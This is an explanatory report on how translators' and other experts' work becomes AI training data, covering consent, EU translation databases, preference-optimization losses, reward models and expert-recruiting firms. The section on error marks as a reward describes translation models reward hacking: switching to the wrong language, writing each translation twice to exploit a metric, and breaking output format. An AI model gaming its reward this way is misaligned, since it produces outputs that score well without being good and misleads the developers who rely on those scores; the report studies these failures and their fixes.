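# Professional expertise as AI training data, and the consent of the experts

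## The experts, their work and the ways it becomes training data

AI developers train their models partly on the work of professionals. The texts, corrections and judgments of translators, reviewers, lawyers, doctors and programmers can serve as training data, the examples from which a model learns. Developers hire some of these people to produce such data. Many others produced it while doing a different job, under contracts that did not mention AI, and some of them now compete for work with the resulting systems. Translators, agencies, lawyers and developers disagree about whether anyone had to ask these professionals first or pay them again. Translation has the longest record of the practice because researchers were training machines on human translations well before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed.

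In *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, the freelance translator Tadhg Mac Eoghain describes translating EU documents into Irish for agencies that hold contracts with the European Commission or the European Parliament. A new document may arrive with 45% of its text already filled in, because software has matched its sentences against earlier human translations. The translator checks and corrects the filled-in text, translates the rest and returns the file to the agency, which delivers it to the client.

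The EU institutions store their documents and translations in a shared database called Euramis, split into full sentences, phrases or single words. The European Commission says it holds more than 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 270 million pages. The Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, is based on Euramis. It translated 19 million pages in its first year and 891 million in 2025. Markus Foti (2023), the official in charge of the service, credited it in his slides, *eTranslation*, to two decades of translators' work, with 300,000 new sentences coming in every day. The trade publication Slator (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission's translation department released a large language model that it had also trained on Euramis.

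No published record follows one of Mac Eoghain's sentences all the way into that model, but it is fairly safe to infer that they end up there. The department outsources around a million pages a year, according to the European Commission's *TRAD23* (2023), a call for contractors, and it can require those contractors to hand over their sentence pairs along with the translation. Mac Eoghain has no doubt about where the work ends up, and sees it as helping to build the technology that will make translators obsolete.

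### What the experts deliver

Most translators are freelancers. *Translation Resources and Translator Disempowerment* (Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues) cites surveys from 2012 and 2015 that put the share at 84% and 77%. Freelancers usually sell their work to a language service provider, or agency, which sells the translation to the final client. Some of the work is localization, which adapts a product's text, formats and conventions (such as dates, currencies and forms of address) for another language and market.

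Linguistic reviewers work on other people's translations. The European Commission's *Tender specifications CASC17* (2017) distinguish revision from review. Revision means systematically comparing the translation with the original and removing discrepancies, while review means examining the translated text for its fitness for purpose and the conventions of its field. But ISO (2019), the international standards body, notes that practitioners use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably. Reviewers deliver a corrected text and often an assessment too. Mac Eoghain writes that many agencies ask editors for evaluation reports on the translations they check but do not pay for the time.

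An annotator labels, rates or compares outputs so that a developer can train or test a model on the judgments. The same person may translate and annotate on the same day, but the annotations go to a developer rather than to readers.

Two tools turned translation into data long before annotation became a trade. The first, translation memory, is a database that pairs each source segment with its earlier human translation. When the same sentence comes up again, the software offers the stored version; for a similar sentence, it offers a fuzzy match, for which agencies usually pay a reduced rate. The European Commission has let its translators share passages this way since 1997, and values the consistency it brings to legislation. The second tool is machine translation. In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch, and this service is common enough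 that ISO (2017) has a standard for it.

### From a corrected sentence to a training signal

In an invented example, a French document contains the sentence "Le comité se réunit actuellement à Bruxelles." The machine translates this as "The committee actually meets in Brussels", and the post-editor changes it to "The committee is currently meeting in Brussels." The French sentence and the corrected English one form an ordinary training example, with an input and the output a competent person wants. A translation memory holds millions of these pairs, already aligned.

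The discarded machine draft is also useful. Together with the correction, it forms a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. Preference pairs, like ratings and rankings, provide an alignment signal, meaning data on which of a model's possible outputs people judge better. A developer can adjust a model on these pairs directly, or first train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgments to score outputs, and use its scores to train the main model. With a reward model, a few thousand expert judgments can shape the main model's behaviour on millions of sentences that no expert saw. But an ordinary translation memory keeps only the final version, so the correction becomes a preference pair only if somebody has saved the machine's draft.

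### Three routes of capture

Expert work reaches a training set by reuse, by commission or by recording, and the expert's position differs a good deal between them.

Reuse covers work that people did for another purpose, such as Mac Eoghain's translations and most of the sentence pairs in Euramis. Forcada (2023), in *Licensing and Usage Rights of Language Data in Machine Translation*, contrasts older and newer technology. Rule-based systems, of the kind the Commission ran until 1998, relied on dictionaries and grammars that experts wrote for language software. Later systems learn from texts whose authors and translators did not have machine translation in mind, so some writers ask whether those authors and translators should get extra pay. Under reuse, the client or agency knows of the new use, but the translator may not. The translator has received one fee, for the translation. Whoever holds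 the files has most of the power to refuse the new use.

Under commission, a developer orders work to use as data. The people who do it know, at least in outline, that it will go into a model or a test, and the developer or a contractor pays them. They can turn the job down if they are willing to give up the income. A close example is EU MMLU, a set of more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions for testing language models in EU languages, which the European Commission's translation department built in 2026. Slator reports that professional translators and translation students translated the questions without starting from AI output and revised one another's work. The department wanted human translations because developers make many multilingual tests mainly with AI translation. EU MMLU tests models and does not train them, but its translators were in the same position as commissioned experts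 because the AI use was the reason for the job.

Recording captures material that nobody meant to deliver. An employer logs messages, edits, clicks or keystrokes while people work, or a company sells its archive of emails and documents to a developer. The employer knows this is happening, but the employee may learn of it from a notice or a policy clause, or much later. Employees receive wages for the job, and the money from a sale goes to the company that held the archive. An employee who objects has to either ask for an exemption or quit. The records also contain the words of clients and outside correspondents, who have no contract with the buyer and often none with the seller.

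### The supply chain in translation

In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), Masaru Yamada, a translation scholar at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, examines the reuse route in more detail. Yamada objects to describing the dispute as translators against AI companies, because the data pass between several parties and the legal problem changes along the way. The analysis has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Legal question |
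|---|---|---|
| Translator to agency | The translator delivers the text, and most contracts assign the translation memory and its reuse to the agency or its client | Contract law: what did the translator sign away? |
| Agency to platform | The agency trains its own translation engine on the memories it has accumulated, or sells them | Purpose: may a company build an engine from what it bought as translation? |
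| Open web to developer | Developers collect published translations, such as public documents, subtitles and volunteer work | Copyright exceptions: what may a developer copy without permission? |
| Continuous post-editing | Translators correct machine output, and each correction pairs an error with its remedy | Labour: is teaching the machine part of the job, and who pays for it? |

Yamada assigns no branch of law to the transfer from agency to platform and recommends data governance there, meaning rules on who may use a dataset and for what. The evidence is also thinnest at this stage. Yamada writes that some large agencies train engines on their own memories, but doesn't name them or give the volume of data involved.

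The EU case does not follow the stages in order, because the Commission is the client, the holder of the translation memory and the developer, so no agency has to sell anything. Since 2007 the Commission has also published part of its translation memory, containing sentences from EU law, and it lists training machine translation systems among the permitted uses. A freelancer's sentence in a regulation can therefore pass to the Commission under a contract and then, over the open web, to a developer with whom the freelancer has no contract, which means two different legal questions apply to the same sentence.

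Yamada argues that translation data have been one of the foundations of today's language models, but rejects the claim that the models came from translation data alone. General language models learn mainly from huge quantities of single-language text rather than from parallel texts (originals with their translations). But researchers designed and tested the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on translation tasks in 2017. Experiments from 2025 that Yamada cites also found that even fairly small amounts of parallel text can improve a multilingual model if the bad translations are filtered out.

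The Commission's own model supports both points. Its engineers started with Mixtral 8x7B, an existing general model with 47 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. According to a plan published by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, they then continued its training on Euramis. The department reports that the resulting model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, but the test used EU institutional texts, the kind of material the model had just trained on. The gain probably matters most for small languages. The European Commission says that Irish makes up 0.07% of Common Crawl, a web archive widely used by developers, and that its own data include at least a billion tokens for each such language. A translator into Irish therefore produces a far larger share of the text a model can learn from in that language than a translator into French does.

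### Four elements of consent

A person who consents to a use of their work knows about the use, is free to refuse it, agrees to a specific purpose and can withdraw later. Often only some of these conditions are met, which is one reason arguments about whether translators "agreed" remain unresolved.

The European Commission states on its website that Euramis feeds eTranslation and its language model, so the Commission's contractors have some knowledge of this use. But a translator about to deliver a job will find no mention of AI training in the chapters on intellectual property and translation memories in *Your Guide to Working with DGT* (2025), the manual for outside contractors of the Commission's Directorate-General for Translation.

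Contractors have less freedom to refuse. Whoever created the translation must sign a statement transferring the intellectual property rights to the Commission. Contractors can upload the finished text to the delivery portal only after completing the rights form and supplying any translation memory the department requested. They can still decline the job, but how easily they can do so depends on the market. When an agency moved all its German-to-Irish work to post-editing at half the pay, Mac Eoghain refused, and credits the scarcity of Irish translators for being able to do so; somebody working between English and French would find it harder to refuse. Mac Eoghain also sometimes fails to send back a translation memory, but that probably changes little, since a client with the original and the translation can pair the sentences itself.

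As early as 2016, Moorkens and colleagues noticed a shift in the purposes for which translators' work was reused. Translators had tacitly accepted that colleagues would reuse their sentences from a translation memory, because they reused colleagues' sentences in return and all worked in roughly the same field. Training a machine translation system went beyond that understanding, because clients could use the system in quite different fields and for jobs that involved little or no work for a translator. The European Commission promises people who use its language tools that their data will not train commercial AI models, but the two chapters for translators contain no such limit.

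Translators have almost no way to withdraw their work. The standard file formats can record who translated each segment, but Moorkens and colleagues found that companies typically remove this information before sharing a translation memory. After that, nobody can identify one translator's contribution, so the translator cannot attach conditions to it or take it back. Deleting a segment from a database also does not change a model already trained on it.

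The Commission describes its Euramis data as free of any copyright infringement. That may well be correct if every contractor signed the rights statement, but it would still be unclear whether the translators consented to training in any sense beyond signing.

### Where the positions divide

One view is that a client who paid for the work may let a machine learn from it, as people have always learned from one another's texts. Another is that training is a new use that needs the expert's permission, whatever the client paid for. A third is that individual permission is too weak to help freelancers who need the next job, so experts should bargain collectively and take a share of the proceeds.

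This disagreement is partly about values, which no study will settle, but people also disagree about facts. They dispute what existing contracts and copyright law allow an expert to refuse, whether AI has cut translators' pay and employment and by how much, and whether people will still check AI output well enough to catch its errors if the experts who can do so leave the profession.

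## How translations and corrections are turned into a training signal

Developers can train a translation model on stored translations, on preference pairs made from corrections, or with scores from a reward model trained on professional translators' error marks.

### Stored translations as examples to imitate

A segment from a translation memory needs almost no conversion before training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model the source and trains it to produce the human translation token by token. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

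SFT loss = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the source, yᵢ is the token at position i of the human translation, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the source and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over all tokens in the translation, and the logarithm is natural.

In the earlier invented example about the committee, the source is "Le comité se réunit actuellement à Bruxelles" and the human translation is "The committee is currently meeting in Brussels". If the model gives "currently" a probability of 0.2 after "The committee is", that token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only about 0.2. Over many thousands of segments, the model learns to translate more like the people who filled the translation memory, including their choice of terms and their mistakes.

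Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) tested this step closely in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, using data supplied by the German software company SAP. They wanted a model to choose the right term where SAP's dictionary permits several. The dictionary lists 27 German equivalents for the English word "transfer", including "Übertragung" for data and "Übergabe" for goods. They first trained the model using only the source and corrected text from SAP's post-edits, which is what a translation memory would hold.

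The team selected 123,518 English-German examples in which the machine had used one permitted term and the post-editor had replaced it with another. The open model Tower Base chose the editor's term 36.1% of the time before training and 53.7% after. A random pick from the dictionary would have been right 24.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that the team did not train on SAP's texts, chose the editor's term 43.5% of the time. Adding the dictionary entries to its prompt lowered this to 37.1%. With the entries, GPT-4.1 used some permitted term 98.2% of the time, but often one that did not suit the context. The editors' choices evidently contained information that the dictionary lacked. Today's models may need less help, since they are well ahead of GPT-4.1.

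Developers also use AI to produce training pairs of this kind. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation research team used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to translate each selected text 128 times and kept the versions that an automatic metric scored highest. This produced up to 10,000 examples per language pair. For another group of languages with less data, the team used human translations instead.

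### Corrections as preference pairs

Training on the corrected text alone ignores the draft that the post-editor was working from. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on both versions together. Preference data usually come from annotators who look at two finished outputs and choose one. This is hard in translation, where one version may be more fluent and the other more faithful, and earlier work had found annotators less reliable at comparing translations than at rating each one on a five-point scale. A post-editor changes the draft in order to improve it, so the edited version can be treated as the preferred one without a separate comparison, assuming the edit did improve the translation.

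Preference optimization makes the correction more likely relative to the draft. The two standard losses for doing this, direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO), use the same symbols:

- x is the source sentence, w is the preferred translation (the correction) and l is the other one (the draft). The letters stand for "winner" and "loser".
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a translation y of x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
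- r(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) is the log-ratio. It is positive if training has made y more likely and negative if training has made y less likely.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets how strongly DPO responds to the gap between the log-ratios, and how large a gap IPO aims for.

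The losses are:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · (r(w) − r(l)) )

IPO loss = ( r(w) − r(l) − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between correction and draft widens. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β) and rises beyond that. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5.

In the committee example, w is "The committee is currently meeting in Brussels" and l is the raw output, "The committee actually meets in Brussels". The log-ratios below are made up.

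| State of the model | r(w), correction | r(l), draft | Gap | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| Correction more likely, draft less likely | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Both less likely | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Gap at the IPO target | +1 | −4 | 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Gap beyond the target | +1 | −7 | 8 | 0.37 | 9 |

A log-ratio of +0.5 means the correction is about 1.6 times as likely as before, and −1.5 means the draft is about a fifth as likely. In the case where both versions have become less likely, the correction has lost about 98% of its former probability, yet both loss functions give the same values as in the case where it became more likely. Both depend only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so neither controls whether the model makes the correction more likely or makes both versions less likely, the draft more so.

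Berger and colleagues chose IPO because the post-edit is always preferred to the draft, and DPO would reward widening the gap between their probabilities without limit. They took their data from earlier competitions at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. The 7,000 English-German triples of source, draft and post-edit came from Wikipedia, and the 9,290 English-Russian ones from the localization of Microsoft Office. Editors had left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6.4% of the German ones, so only about 4,000 of the Russian triples contained a preference.

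The team fine-tuned Tower Base under five conditions: SFT on the post-edits, IPO on the pairs, the sum of both losses, and SFT followed by either IPO or the combined loss. The scores below, where higher is better, come from XCOMET-XL, a model that predicts human quality judgments, used here without a reference translation.

| Translations scored | English-German | English-Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine drafts | 92.78 | 93.07 |
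| Human post-edits | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| Tower Base before training | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| SFT and IPO combined | 95.67 | 95.55 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 95.91 | 95.85 |

SFT brought the model up to the level of the human post-edits, and preference training after SFT made it slightly better than them. IPO without SFT scored low in Russian because Tower Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the source text, and it could not learn the task from a loss that only ranks one translation against another.

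The gains over SFT are small but statistically significant, at 0.3 points for German and 0.6 for Russian. The team also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which may inflate the results. SFT followed by preference training still scored better on MetricX, a Google metric that played no part in that decision. No humans evaluated the outputs.

A company that keeps only the final text loses some of what the editor contributed. The stronger evidence for saving the draft too comes from the probabilities the model assigns to drafts and corrections. SFT on the corrections also made the machine drafts more likely, although they were not in the training data, because draft and correction share most of their words. On the German test pairs, the model gave the correction a higher probability than the draft in 57.8% of pairs before SFT, 61.7% after SFT, and 69.9% after SFT followed by IPO.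 On the Russian pairs, SFT lowered this share slightly.

At SAP the preference step added less, and most of the improvement came from imitating the editors through SFT. After SFT, the model still repeated the machine draft's exact term error 34.4% of the time, so preference training seemed likely to help. Preference losses on the whole sentence and on the term tokens, combined with further SFT on both, raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.3%. Further SFT on the term tokens alone raised it to 56.1%, though general quality fell somewhat.

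### Corrections of a system that is no longer in use

Companies replace their translation systems faster than they can collect new corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Amazon, which had many post-edits, or corrected drafts, from an older system and wanted to improve a newer model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Post-editors repair a draft rather than retranslate it, so their text stays close to the draft. Across 24,220 English-Hindi segments, 55.3% of the post-edits were closer to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 23.7% were closer to the new model's.

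A post-edit of a poor draft can therefore be worse overall than what the new model writes unaided, though it may still be better in one or two respects, such as word choice. Amazon's Hindi style guide asks for conversational words, many of them English words written in Hindi script, such as "enter", where the machine tends to use formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit. Dhaipule and colleagues call preference data stale when, in a fair share of examples, the human correction is better than the model's own output on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the others.

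Training a model to imitate such a correction would teach it both the style and the weaker sentence around it. DPO does not solve this, because it can widen the gap in probability between the correction and the rejected text by making the correction more likely. StalePO combines three parts to avoid that.

The preference part pushes the probability of both old versions down, and the draft's further than the correction's. The model moves away from the error that the editor removed without moving towards the edited sentence as a whole. An anchor then protects b, the translation that the new model itself produced before this training, by adding a penalty whenever b becomes less likely than it was. The third part works on single tokens. At each position it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have drifted from those of the frozen copy. Without this, the model could satisfy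 the two sentence-level parts while concentrating its probability on a few dominant tokens. In symbols:

s(y) = β · ( r(y) + α · D(y) )

StalePO loss = σ(s(w)) − σ(s(w) − s(l)) + λ · max(0, −r(b))

D(y) is the drift summed over the tokens of y. α and λ are the weights of the token-level part and the anchor (0.25 and 1 in the main experiment). The made-up log-ratios from the committee example show how this loss differs from DPO. With β at 0.1, and ignoring drift and anchor, the loss is about −0.04 when the correction has become more likely and the draft less likely. It is about −0.15 when both have become less likely, so training now favours the second outcome.

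For Hindi, the team used an AI classifier to pick about 24,000 post-edits that modernized the style or tidied the punctuation. For Turkish, it used 10,000 unfiltered post-edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 test segments per language on legality, markup, terminology, local formats, style, accuracy and fluency. The main result is the change in the share of segments that pass all seven. The team also scored the Hindi translations against the old post-edits with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and with COMET, a learned metric.

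| Training method, English-Hindi | Change in segments passing all checks (points) | BLEU against old post-edits | COMET against old post-edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 37.4 | 83.6 |
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 | 45.8 | 83.7 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 39.1 | 83.8 |
| Downward push and anchor only | +7.4 | 41.0 | 83.1 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 | 82.9 |

DPO had practically no effect in Hindi or Turkish (−0.2 points). StalePO gained 14.9 points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments on the same seven points and found a gain of 13.8 points, so the Hindi result does not depend on the AI judge, but no translators checked the Turkish segments.

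StalePO improved style and fluency by much more than it reduced accuracy. The share of Hindi segments without an accuracy error fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and by 3.5 according to the translators. Most of the decline came from minor passages that the model left untranslated, probably because it had learned to keep English words too readily. This trade-off may well be worthwhile in a product menu, but probably not in a safety notice.

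The experiment has other limits. Company policy kept the absolute pass rates secret, so readers can't tell whether the gain started from a low level or a high one. The team trained each method only once. Each of the three parts did almost nothing on its own, but the downward push and the anchor together achieved half the gain without the token-level part, so the team's conclusion that all three are necessary is a little strong.

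The scores against the old post-edits reverse the ranking. SFT has the highest BLEU score but almost no real improvement, while StalePO has the lowest BLEU and COMET scores but the largest improvement. These scores reward similarity to the old post-edits, so a model loses points for using the English loanword wherever the old post-edit has the formal Hindi word, even though the style guide requires the loanword. A company that tests new models only against its archive of past corrections could therefore reject the better one.

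Old corrections can thus remain useful after the system they corrected is no longer used, which gives a company a reason to store them for years. They remain useful as long as the editors did something that the new model still does badly. Dhaipule and colleagues accept that once a model beats the post-edits on every dimension, it can learn nothing more from the pairs.

### Error marks as a reward

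A third kind of expert work is judging translations made by other people or by machines. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark the type and severity of each error, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Suppose a machine translates a French sentence as "The committee actually meets at Brussels". An annotator marks "actually" as a major mistranslation and "at" as a minor fluency error. With commonly used weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the translation scores 6. A flawless translation scores 0.

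Professionals cannot mark every output of a model in training, so developers train a metric to predict their scores. MetricX gives each translation a number between 0 (best) and 25 (worst), the usual MQM range. The COMET family also predicts human judgments. Some versions compare the translation with a human reference, while others, called quality estimation models, use only the source and the translation. Google's AutoMQM predicts the individual error marks behind a score. Google trained it on the MQM ratings from the WMT competitions of 2020 to 2023.

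The metric can then act as a reward model. Several of these teams have the model write a group of translations for one source sentence and use the metric to score each one. Four translations with predicted error scores of 6, 1, 1 and 0 would have rewards of −6, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.7, +0.4, +0.4 and +0.9. Training makes the model more likely to produce the three translations that scored above the average and less likely to produce the first.

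Google trained TranslateGemma using MetricX and AutoMQM as rewards, along with a measure of textual overlap, a check on naturalness and a general reward model. MetricX scored TranslateGemma above the original Gemma 3 in all 55 language pairs tested. Google then had professional translators mark errors in ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model scored clearly better than Gemma 3 in seven of them and about the same in the two with German as the target. In Japanese to English it did worse, with an error score of 13.4 against Gemma 3's 11.6, because it mistranslated names. Training on these rewards mostly improved the translations, but the improvement was less consistent in the translators' ratings than in those of MetricX, which imitates such human judgments.

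Relying on one metric can produce much worse results through *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained the multilingual model LLaMAX with MetricX as the only reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX scores a translation against the source but does not check whether it is in the language the user asked for. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. A Korean translation received −2.36 and an English paraphrase received −3.08, both good scores on a scale from −25 to 0.

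A smaller model in the same project exploited a different weakness in MetricX, which accepts a source and a translation, optionally followed by a human reference. The model came to write every translation twice, and the metric apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

Liu and colleagues added two checks to close these gaps. A language detector gives the lowest possible reward, −25, to anything in the wrong language. A word-alignment score then checks whether the words of the source have counterparts in the translation and vice versa, which penalizes omissions and additions. The detector alone cut wrong-language output to 3.96% but left the translations too long, averaging 79 tokens against 62 in the human references. With both checks, the average fell to 65 tokens and the wrong-language share was 4.44%. XCOMET, a related metric, scored the version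 with the overlong translations slightly higher, so it missed some of the same problems. Human annotators who compared the final model with the original preferred the final one in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% from English to Kannada, and judged a further 34% and 39% to be ties.

A reward model can also go out of date during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video platform Bilibili trained a reward model to tell strong subtitle translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by the model they wanted to improve, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. But when they used it as a reward, the translation model started adding content that was not in the source. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, found that the translations improved at first and then got worse. The reward model had learned only from the early outputs and could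 not judge the new kind of error. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it in rounds on the latest translations and also trained it to predict BLEU scores.

In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model rewarded only on COMET scores drifted into vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, and its BLEU score fell quickly. Adding BLEU to the reward fixed this, because a vague paraphrase shares few exact phrases with a reference translation. But BLEU is only as good as its references, and old references can penalize better translations, as in the Hindi results at Amazon.

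Format rules can also create a loophole in the reward. In *R1-T1*, He, Liu and colleagues at Huawei (2025) combined COMET with a small reward for putting the reasoning and the translation in the right places. COMET can fall below zero for a very bad translation, so the model could score higher by breaking the format than by submitting the translation. The team set all negative scores to zero and rounded the rest.

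Most of this probably comes from the reward rather than the translation model. *GRRM* (2026) reports that the same reward model failed badly with a translation model that reasons before answering and also failed with one that does not. Most of the remedies that helped added information the original metric lacked, such as the identity of the language, how much of the source was translated, or the wording of a reference.

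### What expert corrections still add to strong models

The newest systems need fewer human corrections because AI can also make them. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere, a Canadian AI company, automated the whole exchange between translator and post-editor. The model in training writes a draft, a second model marks the errors, and a third corrects them. The second and third models repeat their steps until no major error remains, up to ten times. The original draft and the final correction become a preference pair like those Berger and colleagues built from human work. Because the errors come from the current model, stale preferences are much less of a problem.

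DPO, mainly on pairs of this kind, raised Cohere's quality score from 76.2% to 80.1%, as measured by an AI judge. The team used human translations only in the first stage of training. For the related task of finding errors in translations, it first trained on human labels alone, which improved only slightly on the baseline. The team suspects that the annotation was inconsistent, and it switched to labels from a strong AI judge. The result shows that human labels are not automatically better training data, but not how well labels from more careful annotators would have worked.

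AI judges are also catching up with individual human raters. *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares an AI evaluator that works from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The AI ranked fourth of the eleven and scored 59.91%, against a human average of 54.7%. In *PAMT* (2026), a model's MQM labels agreed with human ones in about 88% of 3,000 examples, but only on whether a translation contained an error. Agreeing on where the error is and how serious it is would be harder, and *PAMT* does not treat the AI labels as a replacement for expert annotation.

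Cohere still relied on human evaluators to find faults in early versions, which had trouble with tone, formality and idioms, and it built training data to address them. It also used human ratings of 24,000 segments in ten languages to choose the automatic judge. The judge was weaker in some smaller languages, and a round of training with its scores as the reward made the model worse in a few of them. A further round of DPO corrected this.

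A developer with access to strong models can therefore probably replace most human corrections with AI ones when the goal is general quality in widely spoken languages. The case for human corrections is stronger where the right answer depends on a client's own conventions, as with SAP's terms and Amazon's Hindi style, or where AI judges know the language poorly. Even there the evidence is incomplete, because SAP's comparison used a model from 2025, and neither Amazon nor Cohere trained the same model on human and AI corrections of the same texts. Their results show that both kinds can work, but not how much better the human ones are.

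## Professionals hired to write, review and grade for AI developers

The European Commission could train on Euramis because it already held the files. Developers mostly can't get equivalent files from medicine, law or banking, because hospitals, law firms and banks keep them confidential. They hire people who have worked in those places instead. The investment research firm Sacra says in its company profile *Mercor* that AI labs recruit former employees of banks and consultancies because those firms are unlikely to hand their working methods to labs that could automate their business.

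These experts do commissioned work, so their own consent is fairly clear. The harder questions are how secure the work is and what happens to other people's material when an expert brings it to the job.

### What the expert delivers

A developer usually wants a task with the files needed to do it, a reference answer, a rubric and grades for the AI's output. One expert may supply all of these, or several may share the work. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, describes contractors grading an AI's financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics.

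A rubric breaks an expert's judgment into criteria that someone else can check. For OpenAI's medical test *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues worked with 262 physicians to collect 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer that earns points on some criteria can lose them for dangerous advice.

In an invented example, a lawyer sets a task about a client who wants to end a supply contract. The attached contract requires 90 days' notice by registered letter. The lawyer writes four criteria, and the model in training writes four answers.

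| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the notice period as 90 days | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tells the client to send a registered letter | +3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Uses language a non-lawyer can follow | +2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cites a clause that is not in the contract | −4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

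The reward is the total divided by the highest total possible:

reward = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

The positive points add up to 10, so the rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.1, with an average of 0.6. As with the translation metrics, training then makes the model more likely to write answers like C, slightly more likely to write answers like B, and less likely to write answers like D. Answer A has no effect because its reward equals the average.

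The weights reflect the lawyer's judgment as much as the criteria do. Answer A gives all the right advice but supports it with an invented clause, and it scores only a little below B, which omits the registered letter. A lawyer who thinks an invented clause ruins the whole memo would give that criterion a weight of −10, and A would then get no points.

An AI judge can apply a rubric to any number of answers, so the developer can pay the lawyer once and use the rubric thousands of times. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested training with rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a small model trained this way scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single overall rating. AI models wrote the training rubrics from reference answers that stood in for expert knowledge. Rubrics written without a reference answer worked less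 well, so a good reference answer may be worth paying for even if no human writes the rubric.

### The recruiters and what they pay

Most of these experts reach the developers through a recruiting firm. Mercor, founded in 2023 in San Francisco, interviews applicants with an AI system and places them on projects. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In the first half of 2026 it billed customers $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that build foundation models.

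Handshake started as a job site for college graduates and moved into AI training in 2025. The Information reported in 2026 that this business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year before paying contractors, up from $550 million in January. Other competitors include Surge and Scale AI.

It is hard to tell how many experts do this work. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid" to train models. But a spokesperson told Angelo that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Sacra puts the number active in a given week at more than 30,000. The five million almost certainly includes a great many people who signed up and have had little or no work.

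Advertised pay in January 2026 ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts, the group that would include translators, to $150 for finance experts, with an average of $86 according to Mercor's website. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. Their total pay for the first half of 2026 therefore works out to between $2.0 million and $2.4 million a day. Among 30,000 active contractors, that is roughly $500 a week each, or about six hours of work at the average rate. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different months, but it suggests that the typical contractor does this work as a side job and not as a replacement for a salary. One contractor, a pediatric hospitalist in San Francisco, works 10 hours a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

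The firms can also cut rates quickly. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, citing "project scope changes". Business Insider reported that contractors soon received offers to join a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. They could refuse the offer, but they could not keep the old rate.

Five contractors who worked on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake suspended their accounts without warning around the turn of the year, and four said they were never paid. Handshake's support staff told one of them that the account had broken one or more platform rules, such as the rule against discrepancies in stated credentials. Five cases are too few to show how common these problems are.

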